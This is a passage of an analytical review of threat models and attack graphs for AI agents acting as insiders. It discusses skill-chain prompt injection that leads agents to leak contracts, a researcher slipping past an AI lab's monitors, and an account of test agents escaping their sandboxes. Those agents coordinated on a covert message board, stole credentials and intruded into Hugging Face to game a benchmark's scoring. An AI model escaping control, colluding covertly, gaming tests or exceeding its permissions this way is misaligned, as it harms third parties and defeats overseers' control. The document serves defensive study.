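Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which is that each account should have only the permissions its task requires. Parisel argues that this is not enough for AI agents, for two reasons.

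The first is gatekeeping, in which an agent cannot access sensitive data itself but can approve or enable access for someone else. Suppose the procurement agent cannot read the payroll database but can approve other agents' requests to read it. A reviewer who checked only what the procurement agent can read would find nothing wrong.

The second is composition. The effects an agent can cause may depend on the actions of other agents it can influence, as well as on its own permissions. One agent that can read contracts and another that can send mail outside the company may each look harmless, but together they can send a contract to a competitor.

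Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a version of the second point. Let cl(A) be everything that a procedure like MulVAL's derives from a set of capabilities A. If u₁ is the ability to read contracts, u₂ the ability to send mail outside, and f the forbidden result, which needs both, then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Two agents that each pass a safety check can therefore fail it when combined. A graph in which every edge means "this alone is enough" needs extra nodes to represent a step that requires several conditions at once. MulVAL's graphs have AND nodes for this purpose, and ATAG inherits them. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades and describes the contribution as applying the idea to AI agents. Of 900 records of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that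 needed several earlier results at once, though most such steps are presumably harmless.

To find risky combinations, Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, divisions below it, then departments, offices and individual resources. If the smallest unit that contains two resources is at depth D, the distance between them is

d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

where F lies between 1 and 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. In the paper's example, finance and engineering both belong to the operations division at depth 1. With F = 1.75, a resource in one is 1.75/8 ≈ 0.219 away from a resource in the other. Two resources in the same finance office are only 1.75/128 ≈ 0.014 apart.

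An edge runs from agent U to agent V if two conditions hold. First, U can write to something that V reads, or the two can communicate directly. Second, the largest distance between something U can write and something V can read reaches a threshold θ that the company chooses. For agents that communicate directly, all their permissions count toward this distance. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach along these edges. Parisel calls this a conservative measure of exposure, since influencing another agent is not the same as commanding it.

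The analysis flags a pair of agents in three situations:

- U can approve access that V would use, and U can also influence V.
- U can approve access that V would use, and V can influence U, so the agent that wants the access can affect the decision.
- One agent can influence the other, and the actions within their reach span two areas that the company wants to keep separate.

The first two deal with gatekeeping and the third with composition.

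In the example of the second situation, one agent submits evidence for a review, and another reads it and decides whether to release a resource that the first agent will then use. The analysis correctly flags the pair, but partly by luck. The edge from the first agent to the second exists only because the second can also read a deployment policy in the engineering department, which puts the distance at 0.219, exactly the threshold. If an administrator removed that unrelated permission, the largest distance would fall to about 0.055, and the edge and the warning would disappear, even though the first agent would still supply the evidence for a decision about its own access. Parisel notes that the check considers only links that meet the threshold. A company could lower the threshold, but would then have more edges to review.

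Since the departments, agents and permissions are invented, nobody yet knows how many warnings the method would produce in a real company or how many would be worth acting on. The method also assigns zero distance between the right to read a resource and the right to delete it, and it does not represent the order of events.

### Harmless skills in dangerous combinations

Li and colleagues study how skills combine inside a single agent. Their tool, KnotScryer, connects the output of one skill to the input of another only if four conditions hold. The second skill must accept that type of data, the agent must be able to see the output, the agent must be able to supply the input, and the skills' files must contain evidence of this. KnotScryer then searches for paths that break one of four policies, such as private data reaching a skill that sends it elsewhere without authorisation.

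When the researchers dropped the condition that the agent must see the output, the number of edges rose more than fivefold, and only 40% of the resulting chains worked when tested. A graph that matches only data types will contain many connections the agent would not make, for example from a skill that writes its results to a log file the agent never reads.

KnotScryer found 612 dangerous chains among 13,598 skills that the marketplace ClawHub had labelled clean. The researchers tested the chains on an isolated network with three agent frameworks and three language models. They planted content where the first skill would read it, gave the agent an ordinary task, and counted a chain as working if it succeeded in either of two attempts. Between 51% and 97% of the chains worked, depending on the framework and model. In one demonstration, an agent with one skill for reading email and another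 for sending it followed instructions in a phishing message and sent confidential contract figures to the attacker. When the researchers removed the sending skill, the agent refused the request.

In two simpler kinds of graph, 16.5% and 18.2% of the candidates worked, compared with 85.6% for KnotScryer on the same language model. The comparison is not quite fair, because the simpler methods used only the 1,062 most popular skills. On those skills, KnotScryer found just 13 chains, though each worked on at least one framework.

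Whether the skills were harmless on their own is also debatable. A second scanner, made by Cisco, flagged at least one skill as unsafe in 522 of the 612 chains and rated every skill as safe in only 84. Most of the chains therefore don't show that harmless skills can combine into a harmful chain, though the 84 are enough to show that it happens. Li and colleagues reasonably reply that a warning about one skill does not reveal the chain it belongs to. They make no claim about how many dangerous chains KnotScryer missed, because nobody knows the total.

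### If nobody manipulates the agent

ATAG's printed rules don't cover an agent that misbehaves without outside help, because every conclusion depends on some agent being open to prompt injection. If the analyst enters facts that rule out prompt injection, the graph is empty, even if the agents could misbehave on their own. The facts about which agents exchange data and which have outside contacts would still be true, but using them would require new rules.

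Ji and colleagues explicitly assume that agents do not escalate their privileges "unless prompted by external adversarial input", which excludes misaligned agents that do so on their own. Their definition of escalation does not depend on this assumption, since any action outside T_q counts, whatever caused it. But three of their four published rules do depend on it, because they begin with unverified information, an unverified database or an untrusted agent. They do not apply when an agent labelled as trusted acts on verified information. The fourth rule blocks an agent from reading sensitive personal data and then sending email, whatever its reason. A company could label its own agent as untrusted, but SEAGENT would then block it from using any tool above the lowest sensitivity level, which would probably prevent a procurement agent from approving payments.

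More of KnotScryer applies to misaligned agents. None of its four conditions for whether an agent could pass data from one skill to another involves an attacker. Two of its policies are defined as starting from private data and from code or commands, whatever their source, so the graph would include a path from reading private mail to sending it out with or without an attacker. The researchers measured how often agents followed planted content, so their success rates don't indicate how often an agent would take the same path unprompted. The graph also leaves out skills that affect each other through shared files.

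Least autonomy needs the least change because Parisel explicitly includes cooperating agents. The graph depends only on permissions and communication channels, so it is the same whether an agent is hijacked, misaligned or working properly. A separate limit on how widely one agent's effective autonomy may spread can flag an agent with no connection to any other.

Two other recent models do not include an attacker in their basic definitions. *ACaM* (2026) starts from what an agent can do and combines analysis of the code with judgements about its meaning. This matters because a language model receives only a tool's description, so it may call a tool that appears to look up the weather and leak data with no sign of the leak. *X-AgentRed* (2026) connects two tools if the effect of one satisfies a precondition of the other, much as in an ordinary attack graph. It adds that when an agent carries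 out an innocent request, the same path can be safe or harmful depending on the information, permissions and system state at the time.

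## Threat models in which the agent is the insider

A company cannot use a map of the routes open to an agent to decide whether to treat it as a possible attacker, because the routes are the same whether or not the agent will ever misuse them. Employers have long faced this question about their staff. They use insider-risk management, which means checking people before giving them access, watching for warning signs afterwards, and withdrawing access if something seems wrong. Several publications from 2026 argue for treating AI agents similarly.

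### The insider argument

Pistillo and colleagues make the case to the US government in their memorandum of June 2026. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An insider is someone with authorised access to information, networks, people or other important resources.
2. Insider risk is the possibility that an insider will use this access to do harm, intentionally or not.
3. AI models now have this kind of access.
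4. AI models can take harmful actions that their organisation does not want.
5. AI models therefore pose an insider risk, and the programmes that manage it should cover them.

Pistillo and colleagues take their definition of insider risk from existing US policy, which includes harm that people do "wittingly or unwittingly". It covers an official who leaks a document through carelessness as well as one who thinks the leak is right. The paper therefore doesn't have to show that a model intends anything. But if the definition did not refer to people, it would also cover a faulty backup program. An agent differs from a backup program in that it can choose actions nobody wrote down in advance.

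The evidence on access is strong. According to the memorandum, AI models run on classified US military networks, and agents that staff create on the military's GenAI.mil platform may work with its most sensitive unclassified data. The platform has had more than 1.3 million users, though that figure doesn't measure how many models can reach secrets. Authorised access also includes a "special understanding" of an organisation, such as knowing where its defences are weak. An agent that has read a company's internal documentation may have much of this understanding.

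The memorandum's evidence for harmful actions comes mostly from laboratory experiments. Pistillo and colleagues match each behaviour to a kind of harm that insider programmes already recognise. If a model secretly reported classified information to outsiders, that could count as a leak. If it copied its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another system, that could count as theft. They group covert privilege escalation and lying separately because these do no direct damage but can widen a model's access or delay its discovery. In an attack graph, the leak and the theft would be goals, and privilege escalation would be a step towards them. Lying is harder to place because it changes what people believe, which most attack graphs do not record.

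Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human insiders pose. This is reasonable if they mean only the damage. In one of their human examples, a network engineer with legitimate administrative access to San Francisco's fibre-optic network denied others control over parts of it. The engineer did not need to move laterally or gain new privileges, and an agent with the same rights could do the same harm. In the memorandum's closing section, they go further and describe the models themselves as functionally indistinguishable from human personnel, which the evidence does not support.

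### Agents and employees

Most US insider-risk policies define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so they do not clearly apply to AI. Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap and suggest that it may make AI models a greater risk than people, for whom programmes already exist. That doesn't quite follow, since a model may be subject to restrictions, such as a sandbox, that nobody would impose on an employee. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already counts sabotage by models as an insider threat, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The code binds only the AI developers that sign it.

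Some measures used against human insiders carry over fairly well to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past both. They also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviour would disqualify a model from access. The testing corresponds to vetting staff, the continuous monitoring to monitoring their computer use, and disqualification to revoking their clearance.

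Vetting an agent is quite different in practice from vetting an employee. A background check draws on years of a person's life, and a new model has no comparable history. But a developer can test a model in thousands of trial situations, which no employer could do with a job applicant. Insider-threat programmes also try to reach troubled employees before they do harm, and the equivalent for an agent is not obvious.

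*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes further differences between agents and human insiders. Security teams usually assume that outsiders are numerous but have little access, and that insiders have a lot of access but are few enough to investigate individually. Agents can have an insider's access and an outsider's numbers, since a company may run many copies that each work at machine speed. Gekker and colleagues say that agents combine "the hard parts of both", a phrase from an earlier article by one of their co-authors, Buck Shlegeris. But agents have no body, so unlike employees, they can't follow someone through a locked door or read a password in a notebook without a person's help.

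Identity systems are another problem because they were made for people with stable roles and fairly predictable habits, whereas an agent may exist for one task and work across several organisations. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a short-lived identity with only the permissions for its current task, instead of all the rights of the user who started it. This would limit the damage the agent could do and make the logs more informative. An attack graph for the agent would also have a different starting point for each task.

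Some safeguards rely on employees being different from one another. For example, companies often require a second person to approve a sensitive action. Using a second agent as the approver gives weaker protection because similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

### Threat modelling for "self-attacks"

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, sets out an agenda for the field of AI security. One section covers AI "self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. It focuses mainly on cases where an attacker, such as a criminal group or a disloyal employee, directs the system. Gekker and colleagues add in a note that the vast majority of the work would also help if a model began to attack without anyone directing it.

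They ask for threat models that cover four kinds of variation:

- **The means of access.** An agent might exploit a developer's credentials, persuade a person to grant it access, or attack a system directly.
- **The goal.** Examples are taking data out, gaining privileges and putting a service out of action.
- **The attacker and the organisation.** A disloyal employee who uses an agent to gain deniability requires a different model from a criminal group that hijacks one, and an AI developer has different needs from a government agency.
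- **Interaction.** Agents may influence other agents or people, so a compromise can spread through relationships of trust.

Gekker and colleagues want the threat model to distinguish, for each kind of attack, what agents can do that people cannot, and the reverse. They also want exercises in controlled environments, standard tests for comparing systems, and regular revision as AI capabilities change. They present all of this as work for others, and their agenda contains no finished threat model.

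The agenda's authors chose its topics by asking experts. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society attended a workshop and rated possible projects for importance from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing projects on the same topic. They combined the results in a formula:

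cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Threat modelling for self-attacks has an average importance of 29.13, too low for the ten most important topics. It ranks fifth in the published list for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 0.65. A project on auditing AI companies scored higher but appears only in the list for importance, so threat modelling would be sixth by score alone. An online collection of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness with an importance of only 8.75, so the ranking favors projects that are easy or neglected.

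These scores depend on very few people. The published average and spread for self-attacks fit only one set of ratings, from eight participants, two of whom gave the topic a 5, three a 4 and three a 3. If one of the 5s had been a 4, the topic's importance would have fallen to 17.9 and its cost-effectiveness to 0.40, below the 0.48 of the last entry in the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the panels were small and that their scale may amplify extreme ratings. The ranking is some evidence that informed people consider the topic worthwhile, but the topic's exact place means little.

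Several authors also have a financial interest in the recommendations. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and model evaluation and whose researchers helped design the study. Lahav and Nevo founded the company and own part of it. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. The paper discloses these interests and says that independent reviewers at RAND, a research organisation, looked specifically for bias. The self-attack section recommends red-team exercises and standard tests, which are close to what Irregular sells. These interests don't make the recommendations wrong, and the request for threat models in particular seems sensible.

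### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies an insider-style threat model to real companies. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment. It defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

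Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public information could be published, and then wrote the public report. The assessment covered companies instead of individual models, so METR can repeat it periodically without waiting for a model release.

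METR organised its evidence under three headings familiar from criminal investigations. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found under each.

**Means** are the harmful actions an agent can carry out. METR assessed them using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

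**Motive** is whether an agent might attempt such actions. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, which provide much of the evidence in Pistillo and colleagues' memorandum. It relied more on incidents from company reports and its own tests.

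**Opportunity** is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes, and the models of the time did their hard reasoning in text that a monitor could read. METR concluded that those models would find it very hard to do the same.

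METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR did not find a rogue deployment or estimate how likely one was, so the finding, like a path in an attack graph, concerns only what is possible.

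The terms of the exercise limit how much an outsider can conclude from it. The companies could not veto METR's public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could have its non-public details removed, or could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its information. METR mentioned removals only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Donations fund METR, but the companies it assesses also give it model access and free usage. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, though readers still cannot judge what it left out.

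#### The planned repeat

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had already described periodic assessments based on tests, real-world evidence and information from companies. After the pilot, METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026. No second industry-wide report had appeared by early December 2026.

METR published narrower work on one company, Anthropic. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's own account of misalignment risk. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that account, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. METR had much greater access for its November report on how far AI speeds up the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),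 but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The terms for both November publications allowed METR to reveal that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it.

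None of these replaces a second assessment of rogue deployments across the industry. METR's findings about means are probably out of date, since it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its assessment window closed in March, four months before OpenAI's models intruded into Hugging Face. In November, another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that abilities useful for AI research were still improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

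### What internal-use reports should contain

AI developers often use a model internally for weeks or months before anyone outside can examine it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but let the companies decide most of what to report. Delaney and colleagues propose a standard for these reports that applies METR's three headings to both misbehaving models and disloyal staff.

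For misbehaving models, the items under opportunity are the closest to what an attack graph needs. Delaney and colleagues want a report to state:

- what the company uses the models for, especially in important decisions such as whether to deploy a new model
- whether models can run commands or change code, with what privileges and within what limits
- how much code written by models goes into working systems without human review
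- whether models can increase their own access
- how the company divides its network and restricts access to limit the damage
- what monitoring exists, how much known bad behaviour it catches and how often it raises false alarms
- what happened when testers attacked the safeguards using a model with its normal level of access
- which security incidents have occurred and what the company did about them

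When discussing motive, a report should include even minor cases of models attempting unauthorised actions, because the aim is to notice warning signs early. It should also present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, admit uncertainty, and explain why any expected evidence is missing, so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

Each heading can support an argument that a model is safe. Delaney and colleagues expect "the model is not capable enough" to fail first as models improve. "The safeguards would stop it" is most convincing when testers regularly attack the safeguards, and becomes harder to defend once models surpass people at software engineering and security. In the long run, they think, the case for safety will have to rest mainly on motive, but measurements of motive are the weakest. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*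 that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

Delaney and colleagues recommend an update within 14 days if a change or incident undermines the safety argument, and a report every three months in any case. Minor changes, such as giving a model one new tool, would not by themselves require a new assessment. This rule sensibly limits paperwork, but one new tool can open a route out of the company, as the contract archive's export function did. The guide recognises that small changes can add up. After each change, a company could recalculate what its agents can reach, without writing a new report.

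*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI developers with access similar to an employee's and publish detailed reports at least every quarter, so that this reporting is not left to the companies. The evaluators would examine how a company monitors its agents, what the agents have permission to do, and how well aligned the models are. The heads of leading AI companies have committed to hosting such assessments. An evaluator inside the company could check a list of permissions against the actual systems, which an outside reader of the company's report cannot do.

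### What fits into an attack graph

Large parts of these threat models translate directly into the elements of an attack graph, and some have no equivalent.

| Element of the threat model | Counterpart in an attack graph |
|---|---|
| The agent's accounts, keys and tools | Facts that are true at the start |
| Permissions and network connections | Preconditions of steps |
| What the agent is able to do | The steps the analyst includes, sometimes with probabilities |
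| Leaked data, sabotage or copied weights | Goals |
| Monitoring | Partial: a graph of whole states can record whether an alarm has sounded |
| The company's response | None in a monotone graph |
| Motive | None: the analyst assumes that the agent will try |

Capabilities fit less neatly than the table suggests. A list of the attacker's skills, like the one in Swiler and Phillips's system, works for skills that an attacker either has or lacks. METR found that agents were good at long technical projects and poor at stealth, so an agent might be able to complete every step of a route but get caught on the way. An analyst could lower the probability of each step to allow for this, but the result would not show whether the agent was likely to fail or to succeed and be noticed.

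METR's main finding was that agents in early 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not plausibly keep it running while the company tried to shut it down. Starting one can be a goal in an attack graph like any other. But a monotone graph assumes that the agent never loses access it has gained, so it leaves out the company's efforts to take access away and treats a deployment that lasts ten minutes the same as one that lasts a year. The definition of a rogue deployment also requires that people do not know about it, which can change at any moment.

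Attack graphs also leave out motive, because they describe what is possible once somebody wants to attack. That assumption is safe for a stranger breaking into a network, but whether a company's own agent would ever attack may be the largest uncertainty in the threat model. Leaving motive out is still useful for a worst-case analysis, since the attack routes then do not depend on anyone's opinion of the agent.

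No one appears to have published a full attack graph of a misaligned agent in a real company. Such a graph would begin with the accounts and connections of an actual deployment, include the steps the agent could take on its own initiative, and continue through the company's other systems to specific harms. The attacks in ATAG's graphs begin with an outsider, and Parisel's example is invented. Google DeepMind's July 2026 catalogue of tactics for AI insiders, based on MITRE's ATT&CK, does not map any particular network.

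Research has concentrated on other threats. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of an agent system they concern and by how quickly the threat appears. Its slowest category includes misalignment that emerges without any planted instruction. Only 9 of its 144 classifications combined one of the two slower categories with coordination between agents, the wider supply of tools, or governance and alignment. No benchmark in the survey tested either slower category. The exact count is uncertain because Chu classified the papers alone, and company work is largely absent because Chu searched mainly academic databases.

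Companies may have built such graphs privately, and they would have good reason not to publish them, because they would be so useful to an attacker. Delaney and colleagues add a newer concern, that a misbehaving AI system might read companies' public reports, and say companies should consider this when deciding what to remove from them.

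## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had published an attack graph of either company's network beforehand, but both companies and a team of outside investigators have since described the agents' route in unusual detail. These accounts make it possible to examine which steps the defenders could have mapped in an attack graph using their own records.

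### The test

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must build a working attack on a given piece of software. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it also sells, and on an internal research prototype that it had trained to be highly persistent and had never meant to release. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says that the prototype drove most of the intrusion.

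The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could contact a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. The service fetched software packages for them from public sources and kept copies.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left out the filters it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents were meant to attack software, but only within the exercise. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would break into another company, and a later OpenAI test suggests that its production instructions make such behaviour far rarer. These conditions matter less for studying the route the agents took, because a stolen key opens the same systems whatever made the agent willing to use it.

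Many of the tasks also seem to have been broken. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from those 198. An agent that keeps working on a task with no legitimate solution has a lot of time to look for an illegitimate one.

### Warnings from May to July

The problem began during training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May an agent needed files from the internet that it could not reach, and tried unsuccessfully to get them through the package service. Within days, other agents were using the service as an improvised message board to leave requests for one another, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet.

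OpenAI's staff noticed signs of this on three occasions before the agents entered Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Training of new models with access to the service continued |
| 27 June | An alert about agents searching the research network for other systems | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
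| 5 July | Unauthorised accounts and signs that agents had gained administrator rights over the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |

The on-call staff in June had linked the alert to agents using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. An attack graph would have added little to their understanding of that connection. They lacked a reason to treat it as an emergency, and perhaps a picture of where it could lead.

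In July, OpenAI responded to the compromised service but not to the agents' cooperation. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise how significant the message board was. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

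### From the internet to Hugging Face's clusters

Once online, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset, and shared them on the message board. Agents had also taken over an application run by a cloud company's customer, and they used it as an outside base.

Hugging Face uses automated workers to process datasets that users upload. Early on Saturday 11 July, the agents extracted credentials from one of these workers. That afternoon they ran their own commands on a worker. They then took control of the host it ran on and reached the clusters, groups of machines that administrators manage as one system. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

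Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). By the end, the agents had run code on 41 production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. They did little damage compared with what this access would have allowed. They read some operational records, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company's checks of published software found no problems.

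Hugging Face detected the intrusion, partly with its own AI tools, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to stop the tests. According to the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

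That alert came from a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own network, which did not contribute to the one at Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents took control of a machine underlying the package service, gained administrator rights on a cluster and read 956 stored secrets. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, Sabin reports. According to Sabin, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also got into real systems during tests.

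### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The tests involved tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR separately examined the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. These agents were already cooperating on ways to cheat, so their rate of joining is weak evidence about the far larger number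 that never used the board.

OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR agree that the agents wanted a better result on the test than they could get honestly. OpenAI and Hugging Face believe the agents were looking for the test's solutions, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. METR's account is probably more accurate, because METR could read the agents' chains of thought, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from recorded actions. Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway because they expected it to help the other agents.

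These agents were misaligned by the definition used here, because they pursued something their developer did not want. OpenAI also calls the behaviour misaligned, though it describes the circumstances as an outlier. No published account suggests that the agents were trying to gain lasting power or harm Hugging Face.

The investigation covered only seven questions, agreed by OpenAI and METR, about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. It did not cover the warnings in May, the intrusion into OpenAI's own network, or the quality of the company's response and remedies. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read in six days, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. They describe these agents as often unreliable, so the counts are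 approximate.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the findings. METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

### Which steps a graph could have contained

Suppose an analyst had drawn an attack graph in early May, starting from one of OpenAI's sandboxes, with the goal "an agent can reach any site on the internet". The analyst would have worked from recorded facts about connections, accounts and permissions, and from rules for possible steps. Some steps of the actual route follow from those facts and rules alone. Others needed a flaw that nobody had recorded, and others depended on accounts and keys that did not exist until agents created them.

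| Step | On record, or easy to record | Not on record |
|---|---|---|
| From the sandbox to the package service | The permitted connection and a credential that many agents shared | Nothing |
| From one agent to another | All of them used the same service | That they would use it to cooperate |
| From the package service to the internet | The service fetched packages from outside | Flaws that let agents use its connection for other purposes |
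| From the internet to a Hugging Face account | Users sometimes expose their credentials | Which credentials were exposed, and where |
| From an account to a data-processing worker | Workers processed what users uploaded | Flaws in how they processed it |
| From a worker to a host and to clusters | Stored credentials and the permissions they carried | Probably little |

#### Indirect access that was foreseeable

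The route between the agents is the clearest case. OpenAI says the agents set up their message board in May using the credential it had given them, without exploiting any flaw. After the rebuild in July, they needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. METR understands that the service was never designed to keep its users apart. Parisel's method draws an edge wherever one agent can write something that another can read, so an analyst using it would have connected every sandbox that shared the service.

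Those edges matter because agents that can exchange messages can pool what they know. Spera's proof about combined capabilities applies to such a group, and METR found that the group in this incident reached several intermediate goals that no member could have reached alone. A graph of a single isolated agent would have omitted those goals.

A partial route to the internet was also documented, since the package service existed to fetch packages from outside. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), by security engineer Marius Horatau, emphasizes this connection and calls it bad design that the isolated agents could all reach one shared component with network access. The paper is right about the connection but understates what the agents had to do, which was to find several unknown flaws in widely used software before the connection was of much use to them.

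At the other end of the route, Hugging Face was in much the same position as OpenAI, which also had no direct connection for the agents to use. The agents' outside base had no direct network path to Hugging Face's clusters, but the company's data-processing workers accepted data from user accounts. A worker acted as a confused deputy by using its own access to process an outsider's data.

Most of what followed inside Hugging Face could have appeared in a graph of permissions like Heat-ray's. The published accounts of this stage describe stored credentials and broad access rights. One credential let an agent list about 54 destinations, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a secondary account, mentions a shared credential with full administrative rights. Narrower rights limited what agents could read. One agent running on GPT-5.6 obtained the temporary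 credentials of a production host and tried to read more widely, but the system denied it access.

OpenAI's own network had similar weaknesses. On 19 July the agents took control of a machine through a recently published flaw that its operators had not yet fixed, then used service accounts that had more permissions than they needed, according to Willison's account of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. MulVAL was built for almost exactly this situation, since a scanner can report the flaw and the access settings record the permissions.

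#### Unknown flaws

An attack graph cannot contain a zero-day vulnerability as a recorded fact, but it can contain a guess, like the hypothetical flaws that MulVAL can add to its facts. If h stands for "the package service has a flaw that gives an attacker control of it", the result for the sandbox would probably have been

F ∪ R ⊬ g, but F ∪ R ∪ {h} ⊢ g

where ⊬ means "does not follow". One unknown flaw in one program thus separated every agent from the internet. The analyst would not have needed to know what the flaw was, or whether it existed. In fact the agents found more than one, so repairing the flaw they had used in June did not keep them in for long.

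If Hugging Face had done the same exercise and guessed that the data-processing worker had a flaw, the graph would have shown a path to the stored credentials and from there towards the clusters. Mapping the entire route would have required both guesses and facts held by OpenAI, Hugging Face, the cloud company's customer and the users who had exposed their credentials. None of them could see the whole route, but each could have found and cut the part that ran through their own systems.

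#### Access that the agents created

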